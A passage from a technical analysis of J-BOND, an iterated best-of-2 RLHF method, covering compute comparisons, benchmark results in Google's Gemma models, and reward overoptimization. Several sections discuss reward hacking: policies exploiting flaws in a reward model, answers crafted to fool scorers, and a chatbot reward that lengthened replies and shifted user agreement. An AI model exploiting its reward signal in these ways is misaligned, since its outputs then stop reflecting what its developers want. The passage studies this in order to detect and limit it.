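A single comparison is enough because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the targets, which are ones and zeros that average to the win rate. SPPO, an earlier self-play method, instead generates K answers per prompt and averages comparisons among them before training. J-BOND can't use a single comparison to target the exact log quantile, since the logarithms of noisy estimates don't average to the logarithm of the quantile.

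Compared by answers per prompt, the methods are much closer than the words "prohibitively expensive" suggest.

| Method | Answers generated per prompt | Can a developer store and reuse them? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct distillation with both KL directions | N + 1 per step | Yes, the N reference answers |
| vBoN | M before training, then 1 per step | Yes, the M reference answers |
| J-BOND | 3 per step | No |
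| WIND | 2 per step | No |

The criticism applies well to iterative BOND as tested on XSum, where it drew 16 samples per prompt, but WIND can save at most a third of J-BOND's generations at each step.

Yang and colleagues also prove a result about total samples. Provided the preference model is accurate, WIND gets within an error ε of its equilibrium after a number of answers proportional to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. No comparable theorem exists for J-BOND, so WIND has a stronger theoretical guarantee, but this is not a measured reduction in samples. The guarantee is also loose, because the constant in front of 1/ε² grows at least exponentially as λ shrinks. The theorem limits the step size to λ, so at λ = 0.1 an iteration removes only about 1% of the remaining KL divergence.

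Yang and colleagues' third measure is wall-clock time. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16 A100 processors, using 20,000 prompts per iteration, and compared WIND with SPPO and what they call "a variant of J-BOND". All three ran on code adapted from the SPPO repository, with changes to the objective and the sampling. They report shorter run times for WIND and attribute them to more efficient data generation.

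At two answers per prompt, three WIND iterations generate 120,000 answers. J-BOND as published would generate 180,000 for the same prompts, or 1.5 times as many. A gap in sampling time much larger than that would have to come from the implementation. The experiment held the number of prompts constant rather than the amount of improvement, so it does not show which method reaches a given reward sooner.

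Practical differences between methods can also make sample count a poor guide to running time. J-BOND samples from two models whose weights change after every update, so the software that generates answers must load new weights each time. WIND can generate all of an iteration's answers from one unchanging model before it starts training. Answers from a fixed reference policy are even easier to produce, because a developer can generate them in advance on any spare hardware. J-BOND's small sample count is therefore a firm advantage over direct distillation with a large N, which uses hundreds of times as many samples, but it is weak evidence about J-BOND's speed relative to a method that draws two answers instead of three.

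### Why fresh samples from an improving policy help

Recent theory describes the benefit of a moving anchor in terms of coverage, which measures how well samples from one policy reveal the differences between answers that matter for another. The coverage coefficient, for which lower is better, is at most the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the sampling policy. This ratio reaches 1,024 at the best answers for best-of-1024 of the reference policy, but never exceeds 2 for best-of-2 of the current anchor.

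*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how coverage changes during training in a version of DPO that draws each new batch of answer pairs from the current policy. If the batch is larger than a threshold set by the initial coverage C, the update moves the policy into a region around the target where coverage is better. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Reaching an error of ε takes a total number of samples proportional to C · log(1/ε). A learner trained only on pairs from the starting policy needs at least C/ε² in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this is 4.6C samples for the on-policy method and 10,000C for the other learner.

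J-BOND relies on this mechanism, but the theorem does not cover J-BOND. Kim and colleagues assume a fixed target, exact feedback, and policies that differ only in the weights they give to a known set of features. J-BOND's target moves with its anchor, and a batch of 128 prompts may not be large enough. The theory supports sampling from the improving policy but does not predict how many generations J-BOND saves.

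Fixed data can also do well if it contains the right answers. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that on the order of 1/ε samples are enough to learn from a fixed dataset with good coverage. This is consistent with the lower bound from Kim and colleagues, which also scales as 1/ε when the error is measured as a KL divergence instead of a distance between weights. Their bound still has C as a factor. Kim and colleagues also construct a sampling scheme, computed before training, that avoids the dependence on C and converges in two rounds.

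Direct distillation is thus at a disadvantage because its fixed answers are plain samples from the reference policy, which cover the best-of-1024 distribution poorly. A developer who already has many excellent answers, written by experts or a stronger model, has less to gain from moving the anchor.

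## Results on Gemma and use in released models

Developers are more likely to compare J-BOND with ordinary reinforcement learning than with direct distillation of best-of-1024. Sessa and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. They also reported that Google used J-BOND to fine-tune several models it released in 2024.

### J-BOND against REINFORCE

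REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The return was the reward model's score minus λ times the log-ratio between the policy and the fixed reference policy. Sessa and colleagues drew two answers per prompt and used each answer's return as the other's baseline, which is called leave-one-out. This makes the answer with the higher return more likely and the other less likely, in proportion to the difference between their returns.

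The experiments compared J-BOND, with η = 0.02, to REINFORCE, with λ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Among the REINFORCE runs, a larger λ gave a lower reward and a lower KL from the reference policy. J-BOND's reward rose steadily, its KL rose roughly linearly, and it reached a higher reward at a given KL than any of the four REINFORCE runs.

REINFORCE is sensitive to λ because its optimum depends exponentially on the scores. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores half a point higher, the optimal policy makes it 1.6 times as likely as the other at λ = 1, 148 times at λ = 0.1, and about 5 × 10²¹ times at λ = 0.01. The right λ also changes when a developer switches to a reward model whose scores have a different spread. J-BOND avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the answers.

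According to Sessa and colleagues, a key advantage of J-BOND is that the developer does not have to commit to a regularization strength. After training, the developer can choose among the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). In a REINFORCE run, the regularization strength λ is set in advance and determines the limit that the model approaches.

In theory, REINFORCE should have achieved a better trade-off than J-BOND. For any given KL, the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem at the matching λ has the highest possible average score. If scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations at a KL of 1.84 nats, while the exact solution raises it by 1.92 at the same KL. J-BOND's target is slightly worse by this measure, so its advantage must come from the way it trains.

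One possible explanation is that a baseline consisting of a single other answer is very noisy, and noisy updates can add KL without adding reward. Another is that the REINFORCE runs used a fixed anchor. Ramé and colleagues had already found in *WARP* that a moving-average anchor improves the trade-off between reward and KL for a standard reward objective on the same model. Sessa and colleagues did not run REINFORCE with a moving anchor, so we don't know how much of J-BOND's gain comes from imitating best-of-2.

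J-BOND also uses more compute per prompt than REINFORCE, because it generates three answers instead of two. This doesn't affect the comparison of reward at equal KL, but it would affect a comparison at equal compute.

### Benchmarks and side-by-side comparisons

Higher scores from the training reward model do not guarantee better answers, so Sessa and colleagues also used Gemini, Google's larger model, to compare the models' answers on held-out prompts with those of three open models from Mistral. Each comparison was scored from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better) in half-point steps. They also tested the models on four benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt: GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (mixed reasoning tasks).

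| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Average score against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Average score against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| GPQA (%) | 26.6 | 31.2 | 4.6 |
| GSM8K (%) | 45.4 | 54.2 | 8.8 |
| MATH (%) | 26.8 | 28.0 | 1.2 |
| BBH (%) | 53.3 | 54.1 | 0.8 |

J-BOND is ahead in every row. Sessa and colleagues say it "consistently and significantly outperforms" REINFORCE, but they report no error bars, and most of the differences are small.

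The differences in the side-by-side scores are tiny. If one answer in 25 moved up by a single half-point step, the average gain would be 0.02. Sessa and colleagues don't give the number of prompts. If the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a gap of 0.02 would need about 4,900 prompts to reach two standard errors.

The GSM8K result is much stronger. On the standard test set of 1,319 questions, the gain of 8.8 percentage points is about 116 more correct answers, or 4.5 standard errors if we treat the two models' errors as independent. On the full standard versions of the other three benchmarks, the gains are at most 1.5 standard errors. GPQA questions have four options, so the REINFORCE model's 26.6% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

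The table has no row for the reference policy, so it's also unclear whether J-BOND improved the model's math skills or REINFORCE weakened them. The pretrained Gemma 7B scored 46.4% on GSM8K, close to the REINFORCE result, but with a different prompting method. Because the training prompts were conversational, it's at least as plausible that REINFORCE weakened existing skills as that J-BOND improved arithmetic.

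### The best of several checkpoints

Sessa and colleagues evaluated several checkpoints for each method and reported the best ones. This is a kind of best-of-n with the test score as the reward, and it inflates the results. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true GPQA accuracy of 28%. On the standard set of 448 questions, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the best of the ten would average about 31% if their errors were independent. Checkpoints from one run share many of their mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller. The same calculation for GSM8K gives an inflation of about 2 points, far too little to explain the 8.8-point difference.

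Selection affects the comparison between methods only if it favors one of them. That is possible here, but Sessa and colleagues do not report how many checkpoints each method had. REINFORCE may have had more to select from, since it had four runs with different values of λ. In that case the table would understate J-BOND's advantage.

The table also doesn't show how scores changed during training. A method whose benchmark scores peaked early and then collapsed could have the same entry as one whose scores rose to the end. We don't know the λ used for the REINFORCE row, the KL of either model, or whether all seven numbers for each method came from one checkpoint. A developer who wants to reproduce the J-BOND row therefore has no indication of when to stop training.

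### Tracing J-BOND through Google's releases

In the July 2024 preprint, Sessa and colleagues say that J-BOND was used in training Gemma 1.1 (2 and 7 billion parameters), RecurrentGemma (2 and 9 billion) and CodeGemma 1.1. They omitted this passage from the 2025 conference version.

The developers of those models were less specific. Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues (2024) first described the reinforcement learning stage in *Gemma* as a variant of REINFORCE with a KL penalty towards the supervised fine-tuned model. When they revised the report to cover Gemma 1.1, they replaced this description with a "novel reinforcement learning algorithm". In the model card for Gemma 1.1, Google likewise credits a "novel RLHF method" (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

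RecurrentGemma replaces Gemma's global attention with linear recurrences and local attention, which saves memory on long texts. *RecurrentGemma* (Botev, De and colleagues, 2024) again mentions only a "novel RLHF algorithm". J-BOND needs only samples, log-probabilities and gradients from a model, so it should not depend on the architecture.

CodeGemma is a version of Gemma with extra training on code. Zhao, Hui and colleagues (2024) write in *CodeGemma* that version 1.1 of the 7B instruction-tuned model was trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, based on Gemma 1.1. The other model in that update is a pretrained 2B model for code completion, so the preprint's claim can apply only to the 7B model.

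The preprint's attribution is credible even though these descriptions don't name the method, because its authors were describing their own work. All six members of the RLHF team listed by Botev and colleagues co-wrote the BOND paper, as did all seven people whom the CodeGemma team credits for reinforcement learning.

### Human ratings before and after

Comparing Gemma 1.0 with 1.1 repeats the REINFORCE comparison in released models, but without its controls. People compared each version's answers with those of Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on about 1,000 instruction-following prompts and about 400 safety prompts. Botev and colleagues ran the same kind of evaluation for RecurrentGemma. The table gives win rates with 95% confidence intervals, counting a tie as half a win.

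| Model | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 2B | 41.6% (39.5–43.7) | 56.5% (54.4–58.6) |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 45.0% (43.1–46.9) | 60.1% (57.3–62.8) |
| Gemma 1.0 7B | 51.7% (49.6–53.8) | 58.0% (55.9–60.1) |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 61.2% (59.3–63.0) | 63.5% (60.7–66.1) |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | 43.7% (41.8–45.6) | 59.8% (57.1–62.6) |
| RecurrentGemma 9B | 59.3% (57.4–61.2) | 59.9% (57.1–62.6) |

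The improvement from Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 is better evidence that J-BOND works than the comparison with Mistral. The largest improvement was the 7B model's gain of 9.5 points on instruction following. Sessa and colleagues point out that Gemma 1.1 7B beats Mistral on both safety and instruction following, but Gemma 1.0 7B, which Google trained with REINFORCE, already beat Mistral on safety and roughly tied with it on instruction following.

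Taken at face value, the published intervals put all four gains beyond chance, but they are surprisingly narrow. For Gemma 1.0 7B, they are ±2.1 points on both instruction following and safety, whereas a thousand independent judgements would give about ±2.8 on instruction following and 400 would give about ±4 on safety. Several people probably rated each prompt, and their ratings of the same pair of answers are unlikely to be independent. If we count only one judgement per prompt, the 7B model's gain on instruction following is still well beyond chance, but the other three gains are not.

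Besides changing the algorithm in this update, Google fixed a bug in multi-turn conversations and stopped the model from starting every response with "Sure,". Raters could easily have noticed the second change, which has nothing to do with best-of-2. Google does not say whether it also changed the reward model or the fine-tuning data.

Results on automated safety benchmarks were more mixed than the human ratings. Mesnard and colleagues report both versions' scores on ten benchmarks, which cover toxicity, social bias and truthfulness. The newer 7B model improved on five and got worse on five, while the newer 2B model improved on four and got worse on six. On BBQ, which tests for social bias in question answering, the 7B model's score rose from 72.0 to 85.1 on questions where the context determined the answer but fell from 92.5 to 86.1 where it did not.

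The 2B model's largest apparent gain is on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, but sources conflict on its Gemma 1.0 score. Mesnard and colleagues report 31.8 for the 2B model and 44.8 for the 7B, while Google's model card reverses the two scores. Both 1.1 models scored about 45, so either the 2B or the 7B model improved by roughly 13 points and the other hardly changed.

### CodeGemma and RecurrentGemma

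CodeGemma provides a second before-and-after comparison, this time on tasks with checkable answers.

| Benchmark | CodeGemma 7B instruct 1.0 | CodeGemma 7B instruct 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| MBPP (Python) | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| GSM8K | 41.2% | 47.3% |
| MATH | 20.9% | 22.3% |

As in the controlled Gemma experiment, GSM8K scores improved far more than MATH scores. The pretrained CodeGemma scored 44.2% on GSM8K, so instruction tuning lowered the score in version 1.0 and raised it in version 1.1. This fits the idea that the older recipe damaged existing skills and J-BOND did less damage. But Zhao, Hui and colleagues also changed how they generated synthetic training data, which could have had the same effect.

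The coding gains are uneven. In Python, the updated model solved only about seven more of HumanEval's 164 problems. On translations of HumanEval into other programming languages, the C# score doubled from 26.7% to 54.7%, while the Kotlin score fell from 51.6% to 47.8%. A better general-purpose training algorithm is unlikely to have both effects, so the jump in C# more likely came from the change in data or from a formatting problem that the update fixed.

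RecurrentGemma has no earlier version for comparison, but the 9B model came within two points of Gemma 1.1 7B on instruction following, despite being pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 6 trillion for Gemma 7B. The fine-tuning recipe evidently carried over to a different architecture without a large loss in performance.

### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), which covers models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, describes its algorithm as similar to that of Gemma 1.1 but does not name BOND. Together with the statement in the BOND preprint, this suggests that Gemma 2 also used J-BOND or something close to it, though any part of the method may have changed.

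The team did change the reward model. The new one was about ten times the size of the policy and put more emphasis on multi-turn conversation. Its size affects the compute comparisons in the previous section, which counted generated answers. Processing a token takes computation roughly proportional to a model's size, so scoring an answer with this reward model takes about ten times as much arithmetic as generating it. Scoring need not take ten times as long, because it can process all the tokens of an answer in parallel, but scoring J-BOND's three answers per prompt still takes substantial computation.

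The team also averaged the weights of models from runs with different hyperparameters, citing *WARP*. Any improvement over Gemma 1.1 therefore combines the effects of at least a new reward model, weight averaging and new pretrained models.

In *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025), the Gemma Team says it used "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP in the reinforcement learning stage for its models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. WARM averages the weights of several reward models into one. The team does not describe the improvements, so we don't know whether Gemma 3 kept best-of-2, the two-valued reward or the moving-average anchor.

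Some changes to J-BOND would make sense because the team used feedback from running code and rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, as well as reward models trained on human feedback. If the anchor solves a hard problem 10% of the time and the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the published J-BOND penalizes a wrong answer only when both anchor answers are right, which happens 1% of the time. Both anchor answers are wrong 81% of the time, and the forward part then imitates a wrong answer. The updates still point in the right direction on average, but each prompt provides very little information. Drawing more answers for hard problems would help, but J-BOND would lose the advantage of its small sample count.

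Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0% on MATH, up from 55.6% for Gemma 2 27B. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, it was rated 1338, up from 1220 for Gemma 2 27B. The Gemma Team credits a new post-training recipe for much of the progress. That recipe also included distillation from a larger instruction-tuned teacher and the new mathematics and code rewards, either of which could account for a large part of the MATH gain.

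Google published no ablation isolating J-BOND with any of these releases. It also has not disclosed the number of training steps, the value of η or enough about the reward models to repeat the training. These settings determine how far the effective n grew, so it is unclear whether a released model went through the equivalent of two rounds of compounding or ten.

Outsiders cannot easily estimate effective n from the released weights. Estimating it from a win rate requires the reference policy and the reward model used in training, and Google released the pretrained and final instruction-tuned Gemma models without either one. The human win rates against Mistral can't be used instead, because the formula n = w/(1−w) holds only when the opponent is the reference policy and the winner is the response that the training reward model scores higher.

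## When compounding passes the peak of true reward

The published J-BOND experiments do not show after how many rounds true reward starts to fall. The closest evidence comes from best-of-n sampling, because repeated best-of-2 distillation, if every step were exact, would produce the same policies as best-of-n with a growing n.

### The gold-reward curve

Gao and colleagues used proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each proxy learned from 90,000 pairs of answers written by a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and the gold model marked whichever answer it scored higher as the better one. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the winners' gold scores. A simple formula fitted the results:

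R(d) = d · (a − b·d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and R is the gain in average gold reward over that policy. The constant a sets how fast the gain grows at first, and b sets how strongly that growth slows and reverses as d increases. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = a/b. At x times the peak distance, the gain is x(2 − x) times its peak value.

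Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they allowed more selection before the gold reward fell. More preference data also helped, though the effect followed no clear rule, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

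Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and selection then favors answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would be less efficient, but true reward would keep rising.

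### A peak at 4 nats

Suppose gold reward peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n−1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147, or about 7.2 rounds of best-of-2.

| Round | Effective n | KL (nats) | d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 39% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 90% |
| 7.2 | 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 95% |
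| 16 | 65,536 | 10.09 | 3.18 | 65% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 12.86 | 3.59 | 37% |
| 24.5 | 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0% |

The peak is broad. Stopping anywhere between round 5 and round 11 keeps at least 90% of the gain, so a developer only needs to know roughly where the peak lies.

Reaching the last row by direct sampling takes 24 million answers per prompt, so nobody would do it by accident. Repeated best-of-2 gets there just by running longer. If the effective n doubles every 83 steps, as in the earlier illustration of a lagging policy, 24.5 rounds take about 2,000 steps. With 384 answers per step, the whole run generates about 780,000 answers across all prompts.

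The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the data, which end at about 10 nats, or 16 rounds. The formula also can't hold forever, because it predicts that true reward falls without limit. In theory the loop converges to the reward model's top-scoring answers, so true reward should level off at the quality of those answers. Those answers might be worse than an average answer from the reference policy, or only a little worse than the best the policy had achieved.

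### Trained policies can follow another curve

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a different formula, d · (a − b · log d), with its own constants. This curve declines more gently after the peak. At x times the peak distance, the policy has x(1 − log x) of the peak gain, which reaches zero at x = e ≈ 2.7. If this curve also peaked at 4 nats, a policy at 12.86 nats would still have 75% of the peak gain instead of 37%, and the gain would reach zero at about 30 nats. The peak also came at a higher KL in their reinforcement learning runs.

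Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently than best-of-n sampling, so each nat represents less optimization. Its gentler decline per nat therefore doesn't mean that it is safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. J-BOND probably falls between them, because its target is a best-of-n policy but some of its KL doesn't increase reward.

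Trained policies can also behave differently from the best-of-N selection they imitate. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Ash, a mental health support chatbot. A model that predicts users' behavior picked the best of N candidate replies. In simulated conversations, the predicted share of users who return rose by 1.0 percentage point at N = 2 and by 3.7 points at N = 64, with no sign of levelling off.

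They then distilled this selection into the chatbot's weights with several training objectives. Most of the distilled policies scored even higher on predicted retention, but other behavior changed. Selection made simulated users agree with the chatbot more often, while every trained policy that affected agreement reduced it. One objective produced a policy that kept repeating a filler token. Online reinforcement learning on the same reward lengthened replies from 116 words to 253 without adding much content. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reward can be harmless for picking among replies and still cause problems when training optimizes it directly.

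Their explanation is that offline distillation only reweights replies the original model already gives, while online training has no such limit. J-BOND imitates its anchor's replies, but the anchor moves, so this limit weakens as training goes on.

### What later studies of best-of-n add

The rise and fall also appears outside the 2022 experiments. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues saw accuracy on GSM8K math problems rise and then fall as N grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that in robot control, too, selection increasingly favors candidates with scores that are too high as N grows.

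Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replaced the fitted curve with a theorem. Let t(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u of the proxy's ranking. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

∫ t(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

The "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem shows that, as n grows, average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. Despite the theorem's name, true reward could rise forever, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. But in an idealized J-BOND run, true reward that has risen and then started to fall will not recover, so there is no point in waiting out a real decline.

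Huang and colleagues explain why a reward model that looks accurate before training can be inaccurate later. If its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is ε, its average error on another policy's answers can be as large as ε · √C. Here C is the ratio of that policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, averaged over that policy's own answers. For best-of-n with continuous rewards, C is n²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. Each later round doubles n, which multiplies the possible error by about √2. If ε is 0.1, the scores could be off by 0.8 on average at n = 128 and by 2.3 at n = 1,024. These are worst cases, but they show that a good validation score on reference answers doesn't guarantee accuracy after ten rounds.

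The missing rule for preference data now has a candidate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution, guided by M comparisons. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise this limit.

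Doubling the preference data raises the logarithm by about 0.69 nats, the same amount that each later round of best-of-2 adds, so twice the data supports at most about one more round of J-BOND. The useful KL of the selection method that Aouad and colleagues construct to come close to the limit grows only half as fast, so doubling the data would support only about half a round more. Neither figure gives the total number of rounds, because p is unknown in practice.

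Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tried values of N up to 8,192, equivalent to 13 rounds, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which was right. Tests on the larger proxies favored the square root. They leave policy training to future work, so the link to J-BOND's rounds remains theoretical.

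### Do ranks resist reward hacking?

Sessa and colleagues do not directly test their conjecture that a reward which uses only ranks and mainly discourages bad answers is harder to exploit.

Ranks do protect against inflated scores. Suppose one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets an enormous score. Ordinary KL-penalized training can put nearly all the probability on that answer if the score is large enough relative to λ. Best-of-16 selects it with probability at most 16 in a million, whatever its score.

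But this cap is the effective n, which J-BOND keeps doubling. After 20 perfect rounds, the same answer would make up about 65% of the policy's output. Using ranks delays this kind of failure but prevents it only if training stops.

They don't protect against a wrong ranking. The next table gives two invented cases in which true quality rises in proportion to the proxy's quantile, then falls linearly to zero across the top 5% in one case and the top 1% in the other.

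| Round | Effective n | Average true quality, top 5% misranked | Average true quality, top 1% misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

With the top 5% misranked, five rounds leave the policy worse than the reference policy, even though the reward model orders the other 95% of the reference answers perfectly. Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test on 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt, reversing the order only at the top of the ranking. True reward again rose and then fell. With 5% of the answers misranked, a softer selection rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers did about 10% better than best-of-n once n reached about 50. However, Khalaf and colleagues needed the true rewards to tune this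 rule.

Compounding also weakens the argument about avoiding bad answers. At an effective n of 128, the anchor's median answer is at the reference policy's 99.5th percentile. Most of the answers that J-BOND now discourages as bad would have counted as excellent at the start. The reward model has to rank answers correctly within the top few percent, a range for which it probably had few training examples.

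Real reward models make such ordering errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs that each contained a good answer and one designed to exploit the scorer. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. For an attack called hedge stripping, one model did so in only 21% of pairs. The pairs are deliberately difficult, so they overstate the error rate on ordinary answers. But optimization also tends to find difficult cases, and converting the scores to ranks would not correct any of these errors.

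Aouad and colleagues also compared best-of-N with a method that weights answers by the exponential of their raw scores. The same data law fitted the peaks of both methods about equally well. We can't infer from this which method has the higher peak, but rank-based selection was still subject to the limit. The conjecture is therefore reasonable for errors in the size of scores, but wrong if it means that J-BOND can safely run longer on a reward model with errors among the top-scoring answers.

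### Without a preset N, nothing ends the run

J-BOND doesn't require choosing N in advance, but Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually causes overoptimization. Practitioners therefore have to choose when to stop training instead.

Choosing the effective n after training is useful because one run provides checkpoints at every effective n up to the last, whereas direct distillation takes three runs to try N = 4, 16 and 64.

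The disadvantage is that a J-BOND run keeps compounding until someone stops it, and the developer's reward curve may look better the whole time. By contrast, a developer who distills best-of-16 and forgets to stop the job still ends up with something close to best-of-16, at around 1.84 nats.

### What the J-BOND experiments show

All the training curves in the BOND paper track proxy reward, quantiles under the proxy, or KL divergence, and none tracks an independent measure of quality. The Gemini comparisons and benchmarks cover only the best checkpoints. We would expect proxy reward to rise steadily both before and after true reward peaks, so the rising reward curves can't show whether a run has passed that peak.

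Yang and colleagues provide the only results here that follow a version of J-BOND over time on outside tests. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations with SPPO, WIND and their own variant of J-BOND, and tested it on MT-Bench (conversations scored out of 10 by GPT-4), GSM8K, HellaSwag (common-sense completion) and MMLU (general knowledge). Each cell lists the scores for iterations 1, 2 and 3.

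| Test | J-BOND variant | SPPO | WIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.86, 7.85, 7.78 | 8.03, 7.94, 7.91 | 7.99, 8.06, 8.20 |
| GSM8K (%) | 76.12, 75.74, 76.12 | 75.44, 75.13, 74.91 | 75.82, 76.19, 77.18 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 77.70, 77.47, 77.36 | 79.80, 80.39, 80.86 | 78.73, 79.05, 79.31 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.73, 65.85, 65.83 | 65.65, 65.67, 65.60 | 65.77, 65.77, 65.87 |

Yang and colleagues describe the J-BOND results as regressions, but the changes are tiny. The GSM8K score dips by five questions out of 1,319, then returns to its starting value. The MT-Bench score drops by 0.08 in total, nearly all of it in the second turn. MT-Bench has only 80 two-turn conversations, so if the change per conversation had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error would be 0.11, larger than the drop. HellaSwag falls at each iteration, by 0.34 points in total, which is also within the uncertainty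 of a single score.

Overoptimization would mean that proxy reward rose while these scores fell, but Yang and colleagues report neither proxy reward nor KL for these runs. The same preference model, PairRM, ranked the answers for all three methods. WIND improved from start to finish on every test, so PairRM's rankings were still useful at that stage, at least for WIND. SPPO, which has no best-of-2 target, lost slightly more than the J-BOND variant on both MT-Bench and GSM8K.

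It is also unclear how much compounding took place, because Yang and colleagues don't report the anchor speed or the strength of the extra penalty. If the anchor moved only between iterations, three perfect rounds would reach best-of-8, at 1.2 nats. If it moved after every update, as in J-BOND, hundreds of updates per iteration could have taken the policy much further.

The decline is most likely noise. The variant's final MT-Bench score, 0.42 below WIND's, is harder to dismiss as noise, but a weak or badly tuned reimplementation could explain it, as could a real advantage of WIND. Neither explanation requires overoptimization. A proper test would train J-BOND against a small proxy for 15 or 20 rounds and score every checkpoint with a gold model, as Gao and colleagues did for reinforcement learning.

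### Setting a budget

The simplest control is to stop training when KL from the reference policy reaches a fixed number of nats. This takes almost no extra computation, because training already computes the policy's log-probabilities and only the reference policy's log-probabilities for the same answers have to be added. The threshold is hard to choose because the KL at which true reward peaks depends on the reward model's size and training data, and can't be looked up for a new reward model.

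KL is also an imperfect measure of selection. In the Gemma anchor experiment, two runs reached the same reward at clearly different KL, so the same KL budget would have stopped them at different levels of selection.

Counting doublings avoids this problem. If the policy has an effective n and a saved checkpoint has an effective m, the policy wins n/(n+m) of comparisons by the training reward model. A developer can save a checkpoint, wait until the policy beats it two thirds of the time, count one doubling, and repeat with the next checkpoint as the opponent. This works at any stage, whereas the win rate against the reference policy is uninformative once it nears 100%.

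HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, can estimate the right number of rounds before training. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and solves for the n at which true reward stops rising. A strong judge can supply the true scores. For J-BOND, the developer would sample from the reference policy, find the best n, and then train for log₂ n rounds.

Estimating a peak near n = 147 takes at least several hundred samples per prompt, because the developer must know how the judge rates answers in the top 1% of the proxy's ranking. Drawing 1,000 samples for each of 100 prompts takes 100,000 generations, somewhat fewer than the idealized J-BOND run to best-of-1024 uses. The estimate will also miss any exploit that the reference policy almost never produces but that training later makes common.

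### Stopping by an independent judge

Developers can instead test checkpoints during training with a judge that plays no part in the reward. The Gemma team did this by having a strong language model compare the trained model's answers with those of baseline models.

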